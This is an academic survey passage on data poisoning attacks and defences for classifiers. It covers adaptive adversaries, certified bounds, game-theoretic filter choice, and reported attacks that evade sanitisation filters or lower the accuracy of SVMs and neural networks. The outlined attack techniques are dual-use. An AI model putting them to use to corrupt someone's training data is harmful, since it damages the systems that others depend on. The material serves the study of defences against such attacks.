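The difference between oblivious and adaptive adversaries can still matter for methods in ordinary use, though. Blanc and colleagues cite work by Deng and others on a natural procedure for selecting relevant features, based on the Lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. In some settings, the procedure finds the right features when an oblivious adversary adds points but often fails when an adaptive one does. By Blanc and colleagues' theorem, the random draw would fix this failure.

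### The price in data

The 2022 paper left open whether adaptive and oblivious adversaries are also equivalent when the adversary can delete or alter genuine examples. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that they are, for every type of corruption and with the same random draw. (This is Gregory Valiant, not the Valiant who introduced malicious noise.) Let K be the number of different examples into which the adversary may turn any given one, counting the original. Let t be the largest difference that the defender will accept between the algorithm's chances of success in the two settings. A sample of order

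n⁴(ln K)²/t⁴

is enough.

For label flipping, K is 2. If the omitted constant were 1, an officer whose method needs 55 records, and who accepts a difference of 0.1, would have to collect about 44 billion, which is impractical. The bound is only an upper limit, and far fewer records may be enough. For now, the theorem shows that an attacker who reads the data can't make a manageable problem hopeless, but it doesn't show that the defender can manage without collecting many more records.

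Blanc and Valiant also used a counting problem to prove that some increase is unavoidable. Suppose a smuggling ring has an unknown number of members, each equally likely to be the next one caught. Customs officers can estimate the size of the ring from how often they catch the same person twice. If the ring has 10,000 members, 300 arrests will include four or five repeats on average. If it has a million members, there will almost certainly be none.

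An adversary who sees the records can delete the repeats, which nearly always make up no more than about 3 per cent of the file. A ring of 10,000 then looks like a ring of a million. An oblivious adversary can't do this. It could make some members less likely to appear, but that wouldn't make repeats rarer, because they are rarest when all members are equally likely. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of records needed grows with the square root of the number of members against the oblivious adversary and in proportion to that number against the adaptive one. So withstanding an adaptive adversary sometimes requires the square of the sample size that suffices against an oblivious one, and the fourth power is always enough, at least for deletions. It is unknown how large a sample between these bounds is needed in general.

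The equivalence also requires examples of limited length. Blanc and Valiant report a later construction with infinitely many possible examples, in which a learner can succeed with a finite sample against an oblivious adversary that adds points, but not against an adaptive one.

*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) shows a gap in a much more familiar problem. Each reading is a list of d numbers with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. The laboratory wants to know only whether the true centre is zero or at least a distance α away. With clean data this takes about √d/α² readings, far fewer than the d/α² needed to estimate the centre. The laboratory averages the readings and checks whether their average is too long a vector to be noise.

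Earlier work by Narayanan had shown that an adaptive adversary raises the requirement to the larger of

√d/α² and dη²/α⁴.

Against an oblivious adversary, Canonne and colleagues proved that the requirement is the largest of

√d/α², dη³/α⁴, and the smaller of d^(2/3)η^(2/3)/α^(8/3) and dη/α².

All of these omit constants and logarithmic factors. With a million dimensions, α = 0.1 and η = 0.01, they give the following rough figures:

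| Task | Readings needed |
|---|---|
| Test, clean data | 100,000 |
| Test, oblivious adversary | 215,000 |
| Test, adaptive adversary | 1,000,000 |
| Estimate the centre, either adversary | 100,000,000 |

For fixed α and η, the gap grows with the dimension until the learner needs about 1/η times as much data against the adaptive adversary, here a hundred times as much. Seeing the readings helps the adversary partly because it can tell in which direction chance has shifted their average and place its own readings in the same direction. The gap remains even if the adaptive adversary can only add readings, so deletion doesn't cause it.

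None of this contradicts the equivalence theorems, which allow for a polynomial increase in data. Canonne and colleagues suggest that a gap of this kind would make keeping the training data secret a partial defence against poisoning, but Blanc and Valiant conclude that private data are not much more robust than public data. Even a polynomial factor can matter in practice. If a laboratory can collect at most 300,000 readings, secrecy could determine whether the test works.

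No fast method is known for one step of the better test. Canonne and colleagues give a fast test that needs about a million readings here, roughly the minimum for any test against the adaptive adversary. They also present strong evidence, though not a full proof, that no fast test does better, even against Huber's Nature. For estimating the centre, secrecy doesn't change the order of the sample size. They consider such gaps unlikely in classification too, because minimising disagreements works against every adversary in the table. Secrecy therefore probably gives a defender with an ordinary computer little extra protection, at least in these problems.

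### Nasty noise for learners with limited time

With unlimited computing time, minimising disagreements brings the error down to the order of η under both malicious and nasty noise. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, by Blanc, Huang, Malkin and Servedio, compares the two for efficient learners, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The result depends on whether the learner must work under every distribution or only under one.

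Suppose first that an efficient learner has error at most ε under malicious noise at rate η, whatever the clean distribution. Then another efficient learner has error of at most about

ε(1 − η) + η

under nasty noise at the same rate. The exact statement allows 1 per cent more than this, and the same slight increase in the chance of failure. If 2 per cent of the records are false and the first learner has an error of 2 per cent, the second has about 4.

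The proof treats the nasty adversary's ability to delete examples separately from its knowledge of the sample. It starts with a weaker adversary that removes a share η of the clean distribution and adds an equal share of its own examples, all before the sample is drawn. The examples that remain after the deletion still form a distribution, and the learner works for every distribution, so it has error ε on the remaining 1 − η share. It may be wrong on all the deleted examples, which adds η to its error on the original distribution. The added examples are ordinary malicious noise. Blanc and Valiant's theorem then extends the result to an adversary that sees the sample before making its changes.

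Theorists normally make failure unlikely by training a learner on several separate batches and testing the resulting rules on another batch, as Kearns and Li did. A nasty adversary sees all the batches at once and can coordinate its changes, so the test batch is not an independent check. The paper shows that the usual method can fail for this reason and gives a more careful method that works.

A defender can therefore design for malicious noise, which is much easier to analyse, and convert the result to handle nasty noise. Kearns and Li's general recipe for making a fast learner tolerate some malicious noise now also works for nasty noise. The conversion still requires more data, and the η it adds to the error can't be reduced in general. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* showed this in 2026, since an error of ½ · η/(1 − η) under malicious noise converts to the 1.5η that no learner can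 beat.

### A secret written in the labels

Many efficient learners rely on a particular distribution, such as one in which every combination of yes-or-no traits is equally common. The argument fails for these learners, because deleting some travellers produces a population for which they have no guarantee.

Blanc, Huang, Malkin and Servedio prove that the gap can then be arbitrarily large. For any number r, there is a class of rules and a rate η such that an efficient learner achieves high accuracy with malicious noise at rate η, but no efficient learner gets even 51 per cent of the labels right with nasty noise at rate η/r. They assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Modern cryptography depends on the same assumption, but nobody has proved it.

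Their rules hide a code word. On some inputs, the labels spell out the word in zeros and ones, repeating each digit many times. On the rest, the labels come from a scrambling function whose key depends on the word. Without the key, these labels look random to any efficient learner.

The word contains few ones. A nasty adversary finds the records that show a one and changes the ones to zeros. If, say, 2 per cent of the digits are ones and the word takes up half of all inputs, the adversary changes 1 per cent of the sample. The learner then sees only zeros, whatever the word was.

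A malicious adversary can't remove the genuine records, only add false records that contradict them. When the learner sees both digits for the same input, it knows somebody has tampered with the data and treats that digit as missing. If the adversary contradicts only the 1s, the contradictions show where the 1s were. The code lets the learner narrow the word down to a short list even when many digits are missing. The learner then tries each candidate key on the scrambled labels and keeps the one that fits them.

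This result should worry a defender less than it sounds, because nobody trains a filter on labels that encode a cryptographic key, and the paper calls the class artificial. But it shows that a learner proven to tolerate malicious noise under one distribution may not tolerate an attacker who chooses which examples to corrupt, even at a small fraction of the rate. A defender who may face an insider needs a separate proof or should use a distribution-independent learner.

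### Learners that ignore contradictions

The learner in that example succeeds because it treats a contradiction as evidence of tampering. Many learners ignore such evidence. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* defines a learner as ignoring contradictory examples if adding two copies of one object with opposite labels does not change its output. A learner that minimises disagreements meets this definition, because every rule disagrees with exactly one of the two copies, which leaves the ranking of the rules unchanged.

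For these learners the gap is limited, even under one fixed distribution. An adversary that can only add examples can cancel a genuine record by adding its contradiction, which has the same effect on the learner as deleting it. Replacing the record takes a second false example, so this adversary needs two additions to do what a nasty adversary does with one change. If an efficient learner of this kind tolerates malicious noise at rate η, then some efficient learner tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2, with almost the same error. Again assuming that one-way functions exist, the paper proves that the factor of two cannot be improved in general.

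As a rule of thumb, a defender whose learner ignores contradictions and provably tolerates 10 per cent malicious noise can plan for an insider who chooses just under 5 per cent of the records to corrupt, provided the defender has the extra data for the conversion. Other learners may tolerate more malicious noise, but part of that tolerance may depend on contradictions that a nasty adversary need not leave in the data.

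Nobody knows whether large gaps occur outside constructed examples. The paper leaves open whether ignoring contradictions is the best strategy in all natural cases, and whether some natural property of a class of rules would limit the gap for every efficient learner. Proving a gap well above two for a class that people want to learn would show that the choice of model matters in practice. If some common property were proven to rule out such gaps, defenders could treat malicious noise as a reliable stand-in for an insider.

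## Who moves first and what each side wants

Researchers disagree about who moves first in a poisoning game. In the causative game of Barreno and colleagues, the defender opens by choosing a learning procedure. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, mainly study a game in which the attacker opens by planting data and the defender replies. Both accounts can be right, because there are three moves:

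1. The learner chooses an algorithm, including any filter for suspicious examples.
2. The attacker plants false examples.
3. The learner runs the algorithm on the mixture and gets a model.

Barreno and colleagues start the game at the first move, when the learner chooses an algorithm, and Lu and colleagues start at the second, when the attacker poisons the data. The third move, training the model, leaves the learner almost no choice, because the algorithm and the training data determine the model, apart from any random steps in training. An attacker who knows the algorithm can therefore work out the learner's response in advance.

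Moving last helped the laboratory that could recheck only one session, because it saw which session contained the 1,000. A learner that trains on poisoned data also moves after the attacker, but it usually can't tell which examples are false, so it gains much less from going last.

Researchers also disagree about what the players want. Many proofs assume a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the learner loses, but a spammer wants to sell a product and cover expenses.

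### Players with their own costs

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam detection as a game in which the attacker and the classifier have separate costs. It computes the classifier that does best against the attacker's best strategy. In experiments, this classifier greatly outperformed one trained in the standard way. The paper studies evasion, not poisoning.

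Suppose a mail provider blocks every message that contains at least a certain number of suspicious words. A spammer's advertisement contains five such words. He gains 5 if it arrives, but loses 2 for each word he replaces because the change makes the advertisement less persuasive. The provider loses 4 if the advertisement arrives, but a stricter filter also blocks more wanted mail.

| Filter blocks messages with | Words the spammer must replace | Cost to the spammer | Provider's loss of wanted mail |
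|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five or more suspicious words | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Four or more | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Three or more | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Two or more | 4 | 8 | 3.5 |

If the provider blocks at three words, the spammer would have to spend 6 to earn 5, so he gives up. The provider loses 2, which is the best it can do. If the spammer instead wants only to harm the provider and can replace words for free, he gets past every filter in the table, so the provider does best with no filter and loses 4. The provider therefore needs to know the spammer's costs to choose the right filter.

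The order of moves matters too. Once the spammer gives up, the provider would like to remove the filter to stop losing wanted mail. The spammer would then send his original advertisement again, and the provider would block at five words. He would replace one word, the provider would block at four, and so on until he gave up again. No pair of fixed moves is stable, so the game has no Nash equilibrium without randomisation. The provider gets its best result only if it commits to blocking at three words and keeps blocking after the spam stops.

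### When an equilibrium exists

Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, studied games in which each side moves once, without seeing the other's move, and one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. They looked for conditions under which such a game has exactly one Nash equilibrium and gave algorithms to find it.

A standard result in game theory guarantees an equilibrium if each side chooses from a continuous, bounded range and its loss is continuous and convex in its own choice. Convex means that the loss midway between two choices is never more than the average of their losses. The filter example does not meet these conditions, because replacing one more word can turn a blocked message into a delivered one.

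The equilibrium must also be unique for the learner to rely on it. Suppose a shop and a mail provider both want advertisements to go into a separate folder. The shop can mark them "offer" or "promotion", and the provider can look for either word. There are two equilibria, one for each word. If the two sides follow different equilibria, so that the shop writes "offer" while the provider looks for "promotion", both lose. In general, such a mismatch can be arbitrarily bad for either side.

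*Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) repaired a flaw in the 2009 theorem. It also derived equilibrium versions of two common classifiers, logistic regression and the support vector machine, and tested them on email spam.

A spammer can often test a filter before writing his campaign, so it is doubtful to assume that both sides move at once. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) makes the learner the leader, who moves first, and the producer of the data the follower. The learner works out how the follower would respond to each possible model, then commits to the model with the best outcome for itself. It therefore doesn't have to guess which equilibrium the opponent will play.

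All this work concerns evasion. In poisoning, the learner's own training becomes part of the attacker's problem.

### An optimisation inside another

Let C be the clean training examples, A the examples the attacker plants, and V a separate set of clean examples on which the attacker measures the damage. Write Loss(w; S) for the total loss of a model w on a set of examples S. The attacker's problem is to

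choose A to maximise Loss(ŵ; V), where ŵ is the model w that minimises Loss(w; C ∪ A).

The attacker's problem has two levels, because it contains the learner's own optimisation. To judge a possible attack, the attacker must first work out how the learner would respond to it.

Lu and colleagues call this game non-zero-sum, although Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, describe essentially the same situation as zero-sum. The learner wants low error on clean data and the attacker wants high error, so their goals are exactly opposed. But the training algorithm minimises the loss on the mixture of clean and poisoned data, which is the only loss it can measure. The attacker exploits the difference between that loss and the error on clean data.

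The attacker can search for good points by moving them in small steps, but needs to know how far each step would shift the trained model. For a model with a smooth loss ℓ, a standard formula gives the shift per unit of movement in a planted point x:

dŵ/dx = −H⁻¹ · ∂²ℓ/∂w∂x.

Here H is the curvature of the total training loss, which measures how strongly the examples together resist a change in the model. The other factor measures how much the gradient of the planted point's loss changes as the point moves. In the laboratory with ten readings, the mean minimises the sum of half the squared distances to the readings. H is then 10 and the other factor is −1, so the mean moves by a tenth of any change in one reading, as expected.

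*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* applied this idea in 2012. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin, and pays a penalty for each training point that lies inside the margin or on the wrong side. The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker copies a point from one class and gives it the other class's label.
2. He calculates the direction in which moving this point would most increase the loss on his own clean examples.
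3. He moves it a small step that way and works out the new boundary.
4. He repeats the second and third steps until the damage stops growing.

The damage has many local maxima, so the attacker may stop at one that isn't the highest. He needs to know the algorithm and the training data, although the paper suggests that he might be able to use similar data instead.

The experiment used pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images: 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. Each classifier learned from 100 images. In the examples shown, one planted image raised the error from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. Much of the increase came from the attacker's calculated changes to the image, since a copied image with a false label did considerably less damage before those changes. The final images looked like blends of the two digits, with the lower part of a 7, for instance, straightening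 until it resembled a 1.

These were individual runs on very small training sets, and results varied a lot between random samples. Lu and colleagues later ran the attack on 7s and 1s with larger training sets and found it less effective, even though they kept the planted data at 3 per cent of the training set's size. A rate of about one in a hundred can therefore have very different effects on training sets of 100 and 10,000 images.

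### Exchanging the order to limit the damage

Because the attack finds only a local maximum, its failure wouldn't prove that the learner is safe. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) sought an upper bound on the damage any attack could do. In their game, n clean examples are drawn at random. The attacker, who knows the learner's algorithm, sees these examples and adds some of his own. The learner then trains on everything that passes a filter.

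Let a be the number of planted examples divided by the number of clean ones, so that a = η/(1 − η). Steinhardt and colleagues first approximate the loss on fresh examples by the average loss on the clean training examples. Losses are never negative, so this is at most the loss on all the training data, divided by n. The learner chooses the model that minimises this combined loss, so the damage is at most about

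M = max over A of min over w of (1/n) Loss(w; C ∪ A),

where A may contain only points that the filter accepts.

M is hard to compute in this form, so they exchange the maximum and the minimum. The learner now has to name a model before it sees the planted data. This can't lower its loss, because a learner that replies to the data could always choose the same model. The exchange therefore gives an upper limit on M. It also makes the attacker's problem much easier. Against a fixed model, each planted point adds its own loss regardless of the others, so the attacker can put every point wherever the model's loss is largest. This gives

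M ≤ min over w of [(1/n) Loss(w; C) + a · (largest loss of w on any point the filter accepts)].

Any model w gives a valid limit, so the task is to find a model that makes the limit small. The algorithm finds the worst acceptable point for the current model, then adjusts the model to do better on that point and on the clean data. It does this once for each point the attacker may plant. The certificate is the smallest limit found.

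The worst points found along the way also form an attack. Training the learner on them gives a loss that an attack can achieve, so that loss is a lower limit on M. If the loss is convex in the model and the filter doesn't depend on the planted data, the two limits approach each other as the number of planted points grows. The defender then knows M almost exactly without trying every attack.

M can still be much larger than the real damage, because it includes the learner's loss on the planted points. Suppose a laboratory has a hundred genuine readings with a mean of 10.0, discards anything below 9 or above 11, and uses half the squared distance as its loss. An attacker adds ten readings. The combined loss is largest if he puts five at 9 and five at 11, which adds 0.05 to the average loss but leaves the mean at 10.0. If he puts all ten at 11, the combined loss rises by slightly less, but the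 mean moves to 10.09. This raises the average loss on the genuine readings by only about 0.004, so the limit of 0.05 is valid but about twelve times the real damage. The limit is close to the real damage only if the model fits the planted points well.

### What the certificates showed

Steinhardt and colleagues tested two filters together. One discards points too far from the centre of their class, and the other does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two class centres. They began with oracle filters, which use the true centres, and a support vector machine as the learner.

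The experiments used 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7, and 1,800 images of dogs and fish, a set known as Dogfish. Even with planted data equal to 30 per cent of the clean data (η = 0.23), no attempted attack raised the error above 4 per cent on either set. The certified limits were 7 per cent for the digits and 10 per cent for Dogfish.

Text was much easier to attack. On 25,000 film reviews from IMDB, planted data equal to 3 per cent of the clean data raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent, even with the oracle. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to whether a review is favourable, so the attacker has many directions in which to place points. The two classes are also not far apart, so the filter removes few harmful points. The upper limit on the damage was well above what the attack achieved, partly because word counts must be whole numbers, which makes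 the attacker's best points hard to find.

A real defender has to estimate the centres from the poisoned data. With a filter based on these estimates, the digits were still safe when the planted data equalled 5 per cent of the clean data. At 30 per cent, the error rose from 1 to 40 per cent on the digits and from 1 to 22 per cent on Dogfish. The planted points shifted the estimated centres and rotated the line between them, so the filter accepted points that the oracle would have discarded. A filter that adjusts to the data is weaker because it moves after the attacker, who can steer the adjustment.

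The certificate depends on several conditions:

- There must be enough data for the loss on clean training examples to match the loss on fresh ones.
- The filter must not discard genuine examples that matter to the model.
- The loss must be convex, which rules out neural networks.
- Somebody must run the calculation on clean data.

A defender whose training set may already contain poison can't meet the last condition. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to compare defences at the design stage, and say that it doesn't guarantee how a deployed system will perform.

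### Attacks designed to pass the filter

A year later, the same three researchers (Koh and colleagues) built attacks to get past five filters. Two were the filters from 2017, now with centres estimated from the data. Of the other three, one discarded points that a first model fitted badly, one discarded points far from their five nearest neighbours, and one discarded points that didn't fit the main patterns of variation in the data. Each filter removed the most suspicious 5 per cent of each class. None of the existing attacks the researchers tried could get past these filters.

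In their own attacks, Koh and colleagues put many copies of a planted point in the same place. If there are at least six copies, the five nearest neighbours of each one are at distance zero, so it passes the neighbour filter. They proved that two distinct points, one for each class, can do as much damage to a support vector machine as any more scattered attack. The attacker therefore has to calculate only two positions, which greatly reduces the computing needed. To pass the filters based on class centres, he moves each point in the most damaging direction and, whenever it leaves the accepted region, returns it to the nearest acceptable position.

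Koh and colleagues' strongest attacks planted data equal to 3 per cent of the clean data and raised the error from 3 to 24 per cent on the Enron spam collection and from 12 to 29 per cent on the IMDB reviews. They tested each attack against every filter separately and counted only the smallest increase in error, so the attacker didn't need to know which filter the learner would use. A simpler version that moved each planted point separately never raised the error on Enron above 10 per cent.

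In another of their attacks, the attacker first picks a decoy, a model with a low training loss but a high error on clean test data. He then looks for points that would make the learner choose the decoy. This avoids recalculating the trained model after every small change to the points. The planted points can also have a low loss under the decoy, so a defender can't find them by looking for examples that the final model fits badly.

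Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps the model's weights small, can make an attack more damaging, even though it seems a natural defence because it limits the influence of any single example. A less flexible model can't fit the few planted points, so it may make errors on genuine examples instead.

These results are consistent with the certificates. One of the new attacks raised the error on Enron to more than 20 per cent but had little effect on the digits, for which the 2017 paper had certified low damage at such rates of contamination. The same attack raised the error on Dogfish from 1 to 8 per cent. The 2018 paper mainly criticises how researchers test defences. All five filters stopped the older attacks, as RONI had stopped the dictionary messages, but they failed on text when the attacker took them into account.

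The attacker in these experiments knew a great deal, including the clean training data and the test set. The researchers also assumed that nobody would look at the messages. A planted email only had to pass statistical filters, and it might have looked absurd to a human reader.

### Neural networks

Neural networks posed a harder problem for attackers. Their loss isn't convex, so training may end at many different models, and each training run takes much longer. In 2022, Lu and colleagues extended the two-level attack to neural networks by training a second network to produce the planted images, which let the attacker improve thousands of images together instead of one at a time. The method alternates one attacker step with twenty learner steps, and each attacker step takes into account how the learner's model will respond. The images keep their original labels.

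They also tried a zero-sum version, in which the attacker maximises the same training loss that the learner minimises. It lowered the accuracy of logistic regression on MNIST by 2.55 percentage points, nearly as much as their own attack did. On a convolutional network, a neural network suited to images, accuracy rose from 99.13 to 99.55 per cent. An attacker who maximises the combined loss may choose examples that are hard to fit but do not harm the model, as with the readings at 9 and 11.

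The non-zero-sum attack did better, but the damage was still modest. With planted data equal to 3 per cent of the clean data, the same convolutional network lost 1.11 points. It lost 0.01 points when that many images were given false labels instead. Flexible networks can probably fit a few odd examples without changing their predictions on other inputs.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, found a much stronger attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They calculate how a small change to each planted image would affect the final model by tracing the effect back through every training step. Storing every intermediate state of the model would take far too much memory, so they save a few and rerun parts of the training to recover the rest. For 1,000 steps, a version that divides the run into tenths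 would keep about 30 states at a time and need roughly four times the computation of one training run.

In ordinary training, a tiny change to an image can alter the outcome so erratically that the calculation gives no useful direction. Engstrom and colleagues therefore changed the network and its training so that the outcome would vary more smoothly. Their attacker replaced 1,000 of the 40,000 training images, and accuracy fell from 92 to 78 per cent. The test required every planted image to have valid pixel values. An attack published by Lu and co-authors in 2023 lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in the same test, though it had done more damage without the pixel requirement.

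An attacker can't normally change how the learner trains, so Engstrom and colleagues gave the same images to an ordinary learner, whose accuracy fell by 10.2 points. The table shows both attacks, with η as the poisoned share of the whole training set.

| Attack | Learner and data | η | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.9% | 92.35% | 89.56% |
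| Lu and colleagues | Three-layer network, MNIST | 2.9% | 98.04% | 96.54% |
| Lu and colleagues | Convolutional network, MNIST | 2.9% | 99.13% | 98.02% |
| Lu and colleagues | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 2.9% | 69.44% | 65.15% |
| Lu and colleagues | ResNet-18 (a deeper network), CIFAR-10 | 2.9% | 94.95% | 89.41% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | Network with modified training, CIFAR-10 | 2.5% | 92.4% | 78% |
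| Engstrom and colleagues | Network with ordinary training, CIFAR-10 | 2.5% | 92.8% | 82.6% |

The two attacks are not directly comparable, because Engstrom and colleagues' attacker could change labels as well as images and replaced genuine examples with poisoned ones. They call this Huber poisoning, although their attacker reads the training set first, which Huber's Nature could not do. Still, the result shows that the losses of 2022 were small in good part because the attacker's calculation was difficult, and that they were a poor guide to how much poisoning a network can withstand.

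### Choosing the filter at random

An attacker who knows the filter can place points just inside its limits. In *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019), Yifan Ou and Reza Samavi argued that the game between such an attacker and a defender has no equilibrium in fixed moves, and that the defender should therefore randomise.

Suppose a learner can use a strict filter or a loose one. The strict filter costs 1 in lost genuine data. The attacker can plant points far from the genuine data, where they cost the learner 4 if they get through, or nearer, where they cost 2. Only the loose filter lets the far points through, while both accept the near ones. The learner's total losses are:

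| | Attacker plants far points | Attacker plants near points |
|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | 1 | 3 |
| Loose filter | 4 | 2 |

If the learner always uses the strict filter, the attacker plants near points and the learner loses 3. If the learner always uses the loose filter, the attacker plants far points and the learner loses 4. If the learner chooses between the filters by tossing a fair coin, its average loss is 2.5 whatever the attacker does. The attacker can guarantee the same average loss by planting far points a quarter of the time and near points otherwise.

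The attacker must not learn the result of the coin toss before he has finished planting data, as with Blanc and colleagues' random draw, so the learner can toss the coin just before training. A system that retrains regularly needs a new toss each time, because the attacker can plant more data after seeing the last result.

Choosing a filter at random gains the learner little, and sometimes nothing. Koh and colleagues' attacks get past all five of the filters they tested, so choosing among those five at random wouldn't stop them. Randomising helps only if evading one filter makes an attack easier for another to catch. It also doesn't help the learner in the game that defines M if the loss is convex, because the average of several models then does at least as well as a random choice among them.

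### Not knowing what the opponent wants

To find an equilibrium, each player has to know what the other wants and can do. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek criticized earlier work, including that of Dalvi and colleagues, for unrealistically assuming that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. They instead studied how an attacker could reverse-engineer the classifier. A mail provider defending against spam, in turn, rarely knows how much a delivered advertisement is worth to the spammer.

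David Ríos Insua and co-authors developed adversarial risk analysis for this situation. The defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's possible aims, resources and beliefs, and works out what the attacker would do in each case. This gives an estimated probability for each attack, which the defender uses to choose the move with the lowest expected loss.

Suppose the mail provider thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a delivered advertisement is worth 5 to the spammer and a 10 per cent chance that it is worth 7. A filter that blocks at three words deters him if the value is 5. If it is 7, he pays 6 to replace three words, and the provider loses 6 in all. The provider's expected loss with this filter is 2.4. Blocking at two words deters him in both cases but loses the provider 3.5 in wanted mail. A provider using adversarial risk analysis would therefore block at three, while one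 that prepares for the worst case would block at two.

Blocking at two words becomes the better choice if the chance of facing the more determined spammer is above 37.5 per cent, but the provider may have little basis for estimating that chance. The spammer may also have reasons to hide how much he is willing to spend.

Defenders of worst-case analysis answer that a guarantee shouldn't depend on such guesses. Steinhardt and colleagues assume the attacker knows the algorithm and the clean data, because security experts have long considered it bad practice to rely on secrecy and because a determined attacker can often work out the details. Their limit on the damage to overall accuracy covers every set of points the attacker could plant, so it holds whatever his aim.

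This answer works well for the attacker's aims, but the defender still has to estimate what the attacker can do. To set the limit on M, the defender needs to know how many examples the attacker can plant, and if the attacker can open new accounts, that number depends on what he is willing to pay. Judging whether η is nearer 3 per cent or 30 therefore means estimating the attacker's costs.

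## What a defender can compute in reasonable time

Many of the guarantees so far depend on finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest records. Suppose a customs officer records twenty traits and looks for the list of conditions that smugglers meet. A list may require, forbid or ignore each trait, so there are about 3.5 billion lists to compare, which a computer can manage. With a hundred traits there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷, too many for any computer, so without a shortcut nobody can run the defence that reaches the theoretical limit of ε/(1 + ε).

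When smuggling depended only on how many traits a traveller had, the officer could quickly get within a constant factor of the limit by counting them. For lists of conditions, Kearns and Li found evidence that a learner can't get that close in reasonable time.

### Fire stations and smugglers

Kearns and Li linked the officer's task to set cover, a standard problem in computer science. Suppose a town is choosing sites for fire stations. Each site has a price and reaches certain districts, and the town wants the cheapest set of sites that reaches every district. Set cover is NP-hard, which means that a fast exact method for it would also give fast methods for many other problems that have no known fast method. A greedy method repeatedly buys the site with the lowest price per newly reached district. With m districts, the total price is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m times the lowest possible, or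 about 7.5 times for a thousand districts. This was the best approximation known when Kearns and Li published their paper.

A fast learner that tolerated enough errors would do better. To use it, we translate the town's problem into customs records:

- Each site becomes a trait.
- Each district becomes an innocent traveller who lacks exactly the traits of the sites that reach it.
- Each site also becomes a kind of smuggler who lacks only that site's trait. The share of such records in the smugglers' file is proportional to the site's price, and all other smugglers have every trait.

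Weighted set cover can be reduced to a problem of learning a conjunction. Each variable represents a set and each negative example represents an element, and a variable is false in an example exactly when its set contains that element. A conjunction rejects a negative example only if one of the conjunction's variables is false in it, so a conjunction that rejects every negative example gives a collection of sets that covers every element. The positive examples are chosen so that the share the conjunction wrongly rejects is proportional to the total weight of those sets. The minimum-weight cover therefore corresponds to the conjunction that rejects every negative example and the fewest positive ones.

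Now suppose the smugglers this best rule misses are false records, and let η be their share. A learner that tolerates η = ε/r must find a rule that misses less than ε, or rη, of the remaining smugglers, so its plan costs roughly r times the minimum. Kearns and Li prove a factor of 2r because they have to find the right ε by trial. For example, a learner that tolerated ε/3 would produce a plan costing at most six times the minimum for any number of districts, while the greedy method's guarantee gets worse as the town grows.

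This result covers only learners that output a list of conditions. A learner that outputs another kind of rule wouldn't produce a choice of sites, so it might tolerate more errors.

Kearns and Li also used the connection in the other direction, to build a learner from the greedy method. The officer treats each possible condition as a site that "reaches" the innocents who fail it, and gives it a weight equal to the share of the smugglers' file that fails it. If the true rule has s conditions, at most a share η of that file fails each one, so their total weight is at most sη. The greedy method finds a list of conditions that still clears nearly all the innocents and whose total weight is only a logarithmic factor larger. The learner can therefore tolerate an error rate of about ε/s, divided by logarithmic factors, and adding irrelevant traits barely lowers that rate.

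### Waiting for a clean batch

Kearns and Li's general method reruns a fast learner on fresh batches of examples in the hope that one batch is free of errors. If the learner needs m examples and the malicious error rate is η, a batch is clean with probability (1 − η)^m, which is close to e^(−ηm). At η = (ln m)/m this is about 1/m, so the learner has to be run on around m batches, which is manageable. Doubling η raises that number to about m². At a fixed rate of 10 per cent, a learner that needs 300 examples would get one clean batch in about 50 trillion. The method is therefore practical for malicious error rates of order (log m)/m but not for much higher ones.

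The number of examples needed, m, grows with the complexity of the rules. For a class of VC dimension d, every learner needs at least on the order of d/ε examples, so the recipe can't tolerate a contamination rate much above ε/d, apart from a logarithmic factor. The theoretical limit of ε/(1 + ε) doesn't depend on d.

### Halfspaces

Researchers have studied this gap most closely for halfspaces, also called linear separators. A halfspace classifies an example by whether a weighted sum of its d features is above a threshold. Linear support vector machines and many spam filters use halfspaces. Learning one from clean data is easy, but finding the one that disagrees with the fewest labels in corrupted data is NP-hard. For arbitrary distributions of genuine examples, the tolerable corruption rate stayed at about ε/d for many years.

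Later work made progress by assuming more about the genuine examples. In the simplest case, they lie evenly throughout a ball of radius 1, and the boundary passes through the centre. A learner can then reflect each negative example through the centre, average all the examples, and use the result as its weights. When the number of features, d, is large, a genuine example contributes only about 1/√d in the right direction, and the sideways contributions cancel. A false example can contribute 1 sideways, and all the false ones can point the same way. With 10,000 features, one false example can therefore outweigh about a hundred genuine ones. In 2005, Kalai and co-authors showed that averaging tolerates malicious noise of order ε/√d, and that first removing examples that lie suspiciously close together raises this to about ε/d^(1/4).

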